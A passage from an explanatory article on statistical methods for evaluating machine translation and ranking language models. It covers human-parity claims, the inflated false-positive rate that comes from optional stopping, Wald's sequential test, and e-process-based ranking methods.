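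In a second paper, *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*, Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020) say the re-evaluations used non-standard methods of significance testing. This is fair for TrueSkill clusters outside WMT, but not for the sign test, which WMT itself had applied to every pair of systems.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn also repeated the Microsoft evaluation with more text. Crowd workers scored sentences originally written in Chinese in their proper order and then scored each document as a whole.

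| What workers scored | Distinct texts per translation | Human | Microsoft | Gap | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in context | about 900 | 0.143 | 0.036 | 0.107 | Yes |
| Whole documents | about 110 | 0.184 | 0.050 | 0.134 | No |

The human translation was significantly better when workers scored sentences. When they scored documents, the gap was larger but not significant, because there were so few scores. By Microsoft's definition, the same translations had reached parity when scored as documents but not when scored as sentences. Graham and colleagues included the document scores to show this problem.

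They consider one tie in the sentence scores legitimate. Machine output corrected by people scored 0.038, almost the same as Microsoft's 0.036, and the test had enough power to detect a moderate difference. If each distinct sentence counts once, the 90% interval for the gap is roughly −0.08 to 0.08 standard deviations. That would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1, but this margin is too generous for a parity claim because it is almost as large as the human lead of 0.107.

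### Average quality and individual sentences

Human and machine translations with equal average scores can also differ in quality on individual segments. Graham, Federmann and colleagues collected at least 15 scores for each human translation and each translation by Facebook's system of 540 segments from WMT 2019. From English to Russian, where the official result was a tie, the machine translation scored below 50 and the human one above 50 on 12 segments, and the reverse never happened. In one of the 12, the machine translated a reference to someone from Capitol Hill as an unknown person standing on a hill.

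In English-to-German translation, only two segments had a poor machine translation and a good human one. Someone who needs to avoid serious mistakes would want such counts as well as the average, and neither a TrueSkill rating nor a sign test provides them.

### What WMT's latest evaluations show

Machine translation has improved greatly since 2019 and now beats some professional translations. In WMT's 2024 evaluation, the human reference was in the winning cluster, alone or with systems, for 7 of 11 language pairs. For the reasons above, this does not establish equality. In the other four language pairs, at least one system finished in a higher cluster than the human, which shows only that it beat one particular human translation.

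*REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations. It uses WMT campaigns in which annotators mark each error, and ranks the human reference among the systems in each campaign. Some of these campaigns cannot show whether systems equal humans. For Chinese to English in 2022, annotators marked 30,000 translations but no human reference, and only one rater judged each segment.

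The much larger 2026 evaluation contains 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Its size doesn't help establish parity with humans, because that requires a human translation for comparison. WMT announced that any references for the 2026 test data would be machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected and checked. *In the Blind* describes one such reference, which software chose from machine output. Annotators scored it alongside the other systems, so a system that ties with it has matched other machines.

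## Stopping as soon as the evidence is enough

An organiser who fixes the number of judgements in advance will often collect more than necessary. If judges turn out to prefer system A 80% of the time, about 20 untied judgements would usually have been enough to show a difference, but an organiser who planned for a 60% preference will have collected 194. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is clear would save judgements, but it makes an ordinary significance test more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist.

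### What repeated checking does to a test

Suppose two systems are equally good, there are no ties, and the organiser runs a sign test after every judgement. The earliest possible significant result is 6 to 0 (p = 0.03), which happens by chance 3.1% of the time, counting wins for either system. Otherwise, the next possible significant result is 8 to 1 after nine judgements (p = 0.04). The chance of finding a false difference within nine judgements is therefore 5.5%, already above the 5% limit, and further checks can only raise it.

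Medical statisticians studied this problem because it is hard to ignore a trial's results while patients are still joining. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the overall rate at which a researcher finds a difference that isn't real when testing at the 5% level at equally spaced points in a trial.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
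| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The false-positive rate grows more slowly than it would for separate tests, because each check reuses all the earlier data. But it never stops growing, so an organiser who continues for long enough will always find a "significant" difference between two identical systems.

Repeated checks also raise the error rate for rankings. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate language models answering 2,000 questions. They compared every pair using either McNemar's exact test, which is a sign test on the questions that only one of the two models got right, or an approximate test. They then applied Holm's correction and turned the significant differences into ranges of ranks. With a single check, at least one range was wrong in 3.3% of runs using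 the exact test and 3.6% using the approximate one. With 200 checks, the rates were 30% and 51%.

An organiser who knows how many times they will check the results can use the same stricter significance threshold at every check. For ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Dividing 5% by ten would give 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because each check includes the data from earlier ones. The organiser has to fix the schedule in advance, so they cannot add an eleventh check when the tenth is nearly significant.

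### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians say that stopping early is not a problem for them, because the Bayes factor doesn't depend on why the researcher stopped. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016) explains that a stopping rule makes some results more likely, such as p-values just below 0.05, but does so equally under both hypotheses, so the ratio stays the same.

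*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) describes a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that supports this. Rouder generated 20,000 data sets in which the true effect was zero and 20,000 in which it was drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. He stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, for example, that hypothesis had produced the data about 3.5 times as often as the other, so the odds were accurate under this stopping rule.

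This works because Rouder drew the true effects from the same distribution that the analysis assumed. De Heide and Grünwald point out that most researchers choose a starting belief for convenience, and that the guarantee can then fail. TrueSkill's default settings are also a starting belief chosen for convenience.

Suppose an organiser uses the Xbox settings, with no drift or draws, and stops when TrueSkill gives one system a 97.5% probability of being better. Five wins in a row are enough, because they raise the probability from 50% to 97.9%. How far to trust that figure depends on the systems:

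- If skills vary as widely as the Xbox settings assume, a system that starts with five straight wins is the better one more than 99% of the time.
- If the systems are close, with true win shares anywhere from 45% to 55%, it is the better one only 62% of the time.
- If the systems are exactly equal, one of them wins the first five judgements 6.25% of the time, so the rate of false differences is above 5% after five judgements.

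TrueSkill has no setting that limits this error rate. With the usual drift, the ratings of two equal systems never settle, and eventually a chance run of wins takes the probability past the threshold. In the settings that Sakaguchi and colleagues published for translation, β depends on the total number of judgements, so the organiser would have to know that number before starting.

Some Bayesian methods limit the error rate. A Bayes factor can test the hypothesis that judges have no preference. If that hypothesis is true, the chance of ever seeing a Bayes factor of 20 or more against it is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks. TrueSkill's probability compares "A is better" with "B is better" and leaves out the possibility of no preference, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

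### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald described a test designed for continuous checking. It compares two hypotheses, for example that judges prefer A 50% of the time and that they prefer A 60% of the time. A win for A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. The researcher multiplies these factors as the judgements arrive, and stops to accept 60% if the product rises to 16 or 50% if it falls to 0.21. These limits give a 5% chance of wrongly accepting 60% and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting 50%.

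If the true share is 60%, the test ends after roughly 100 judgements on average, while a fixed-size test that is also one-sided needs about 153. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer judgements on average when either hypothesis is true.

The test is less useful when neither hypothesis is true. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, suggest that it never became common in clinical trials because a trial might not reach a decision if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. With preferences the test does end, but its result is not very informative in this case. If the true share is 55%, it accepts the 60% hypothesis a little over a third of the time and the 50% hypothesis otherwise.

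### An e-process, step by step

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an organiser may check after every judgement without raising the error rate above its limit. The simplest one for preferences uses the same factors as Wald's test, but has no lower limit and tracks both systems:

1. Start the evidence for A and the evidence for B at 1.
2. When a judge prefers A, multiply the evidence for A by 1.2 and the evidence for B by 0.8. When a judge prefers B, do the reverse.
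3. After a tie, leave both unchanged.
4. When either number reaches 20, stop and declare that system better.

The evidence for A behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets a fifth of it on A before every judgement. Each judgement multiplies the money by 1.2 if it favours A and by 0.8 if it favours B. If the systems are equal, the average factor is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the gambler expects to break even. If B is better, the gambler expects to lose. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If that happened more than one time in twenty, the gambler would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible if A is no better than B. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

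| Judgements for A | Judgements for B | Evidence for A | p-value from a sign test planned for that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 17 | 0 | 22.2 | 0.00002 |
| 30 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.5 | 0.057 |
| 90 | 60 | 20.5 | 0.02 |

Five straight wins, which would satisfy the TrueSkill rule above, raise the evidence only to 2.5. It takes 17 straight wins to reach 20.

The average number of judgements follows from the logarithms. A win adds 0.182 to the logarithm of the evidence and a loss subtracts 0.223. At a true share of 60%, the average gain per judgement is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.0201. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching it takes about 149 judgements on average. (The exact figure is slightly higher because the last win usually takes the evidence a little past the limit.)

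The limit of 20 keeps the chance of choosing the worse system below 5%. If the systems are exactly equal, either number could reach 20 by luck, so the chance of finding a false difference could be nearly 10%. Raising the limit to 40 brings that chance below 5%, but increases the average number of judgements at a 60% share to about 183.

The sign test's 5% level also covers exact equality, so the e-process's average of 183 judgements is the fairer figure to compare with the 194 that the sign test needs for 80% power. The e-process has no fixed number of judgements, so it will eventually detect a 60% preference if the organiser keeps collecting them. A fixed-size test needs about 319 judgements to detect that preference 95% of the time.

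The number of judgements also varies a lot between runs. With a limit of 40, about a third of runs need more than 194 judgements. An organiser who can collect only 194 would therefore detect the difference about 65% of the time with an e-process, compared with 80% with the sign test. A fixed-size test is the better choice unless the organiser can collect more judgements when a run needs them.

Stopping early also exaggerates the winner's lead, as small studies do. To reach the stopping threshold of 40 within 50 judgements, a system has to win at least 37 of them, or 74%, even if it would win only 60% in the long run. The organiser can trust that A is better, but not the measured size of its lead.

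The guarantee also requires each judgement to be a fair bet given all the earlier ones. If the first 40 judgements come from one judge who likes A's style, the evidence can reach the limit even if judges in general have no preference. Mixing the judges and using a new sentence each time reduces this risk.

### Choosing the size of the bet

Factors of 1.2 and 0.8 suit a true share of 60%. The organiser doesn't know the true share, and a bet of the wrong size can require many more judgements. The table gives the average number needed to reach 40.

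| True share of wins | Factors 1.1 and 0.9 (suit 55%) | Factors 1.2 and 0.8 (suit 60%) | Factors 1.6 and 0.4 (suit 80%) | Sign test, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67 | 36 | 19 | 20 |
| 60% | 245 | 183 | may never stop | 194 |
| 55% | 737 | may never stop | may never stop | 783 |

Betting too little only slows the process down, but betting too much can make the evidence shrink even though A is better, because the losses reduce it by more than the wins increase it.

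Khosravi and Huo deal with this by averaging the wealth of five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of their money. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, and this one is always at least a fifth of the most successful gambler's wealth. In their simulation with six equal models and 200 checks, a ranking method built on these averages was wrong in 1.6% of runs. The alternative is to adjust the bet as the results come in, which keeps the guarantee as long as the organiser sets each bet before seeing the next judgement.

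### Ranking with a tenth of the judgements

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use an e-process to decide which language model is better in each pair that their sorting algorithm compares. Merge sort, a common sorting method, needs at most 213 of these decisions to order 46 models, which form 1,035 pairs.

The method also saves judgements by using a language model to choose prompts. Before each judgement, the model reads the available prompts and some earlier results and picks prompts that are likely to produce a clear preference. Choosing prompts this way could bias the result, so the method divides each factor by the ratio of the prompt's probability of being picked to its normal probability. Bad predictions by the model then slow the process down but don't raise the error rate.

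The method also allows a different error rate for each pair. It uses 20 pilot judgements to estimate how close two models are, and allows a higher error rate when the pair would take many judgements to decide or when swapping the two models would hardly change the quality of the ranking. The highest rate it could allow in the experiments was 99%, at which a single preference can be enough to decide a pair.

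They tested this by replaying stored preferences from three collections. LMArena and PPE contain people's votes between models on Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4, so that collection is weaker evidence about human judges. The quality score is the percentage of preferences that agree with the ranking, averaged over all pairs, so a random order scores 50.

| Method | LMArena (46 models) | PPE (19 models) | UltraFeedback (17 models) |
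|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort with e-processes | 61.0, using 9.7% of judgements | 59.3, using 21.8% | 74.7, using 6.8% |
| Merge sort with e-processes | 60.1, using 9.7% | 58.3, using 21.7% | 74.5, using 7.6% |
| Older active ranking | 59.8, using 72.9% | 57.4, using 51.8% | 65.4, using 64.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 62.6, using all | 59.8, using all | 75.0, using all |
| Upper limit for any ranking | 63.7 | 60.8 | 75.2 |

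The new method came close to Bradley-Terry with far fewer judgements. The older method, from Heckel and colleagues (2019), tracks each model's share of wins and stops when the models' confidence intervals separate. It used more than half of the judgements and produced the worst ranking in every collection.

The quality scores can only vary within a narrow range, so the methods look closer than they are. On LMArena, Bradley-Terry scored 12.6 points better than a random order and quicksort scored 11.0 points better, so quicksort lost about an eighth of Bradley-Terry's advantage. On UltraFeedback, quicksort lost almost nothing.

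Most of the saving came from sorting and stopping early. On LMArena, quicksort with random prompts and the same 5% error rate for every pair needed 15.6% of the judgements. Varying the error rate reduced this to 13.4%, and choosing the prompts reduced it to 9.7%.

The method ranks every model, even where the data do not show which of two models is better. Among ten of the PPE models, a sign test on all the stored votes found a significant difference for 22 of the 45 pairs. The merge-sort ranking reversed the order the votes favoured in only one of those 22 pairs, but in nine of the other 23 (39%), which is not much better than guessing.

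With 213 comparisons, a 5% error rate for each pair allows about ten wrong answers on average. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the error rate for the whole ranking, but it holds only if the error rates of all the pairs add up to no more than that limit.

They did not include TrueSkill among the methods they compared, so it is unknown which of the two needs fewer judgements for a ranking of the same quality. They fitted Bradley-Terry only to the full set of votes, so it is also unknown how well it would have done with a random tenth of them. A fair test would give all three methods the same number of judgements. TrueSkill would also need a stopping rule, because it has none of its own.

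*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) simulates WMT machine translation evaluations with a fixed budget, using the results so far to choose which system people score next. One of its rules picks each system with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With ten systems, the leader gets about 34% of the scores and the last system about 3%. The method improves the ranking of the best systems, but because judging stops when the budget is spent, it doesn't limit the chance of a false difference.

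### Limiting errors over a whole ranking

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, use e-processes to limit the chance that a ranking contains any false claim. Their method, SERPANT, runs two e-processes for every pair of models, one in each direction, with a Bonferroni-style correction for the number of tests. It chooses the next comparisons tournament-style and leaves a pair unordered when the evidence is too weak. It can also identify the top few models without ranking the rest.

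With 13 systems there are 156 e-processes, so the evidence for a pair has to reach 156 × 20 = 3,120 instead of 20. The number of judgements needed rises much less than this threshold because each judgement multiplies the evidence. At a 60% share, with the factors 1.2 and 0.8, reaching 3,120 takes about 400 judgements on average. The sign test with Bonferroni's correction needs 450 judgements per pair for 80% power, and the organiser may look at its result only once.

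Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave SERPANT the same number of judgements their quicksort method used for a full ranking. It settled none of the pairs on LMArena, 0.6% on PPE and 36.6% on UltraFeedback. They explain that SERPANT spreads its judgements over all the pairs. On PPE, that leaves about 17 per pair. With 19 models, the evidence has to reach 6,840 to settle a pair, and even 17 straight wins that each multiplied it by 1.6 would bring it only to about 2,950.

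The comparison is not quite even because SERPANT limits the chance of a single false claim to 5%, while the quicksort method could accept much higher error rates for close pairs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also describe SERPANT as judging every unsettled pair in each round, which may not be the tournament rule that Gu and colleagues propose.
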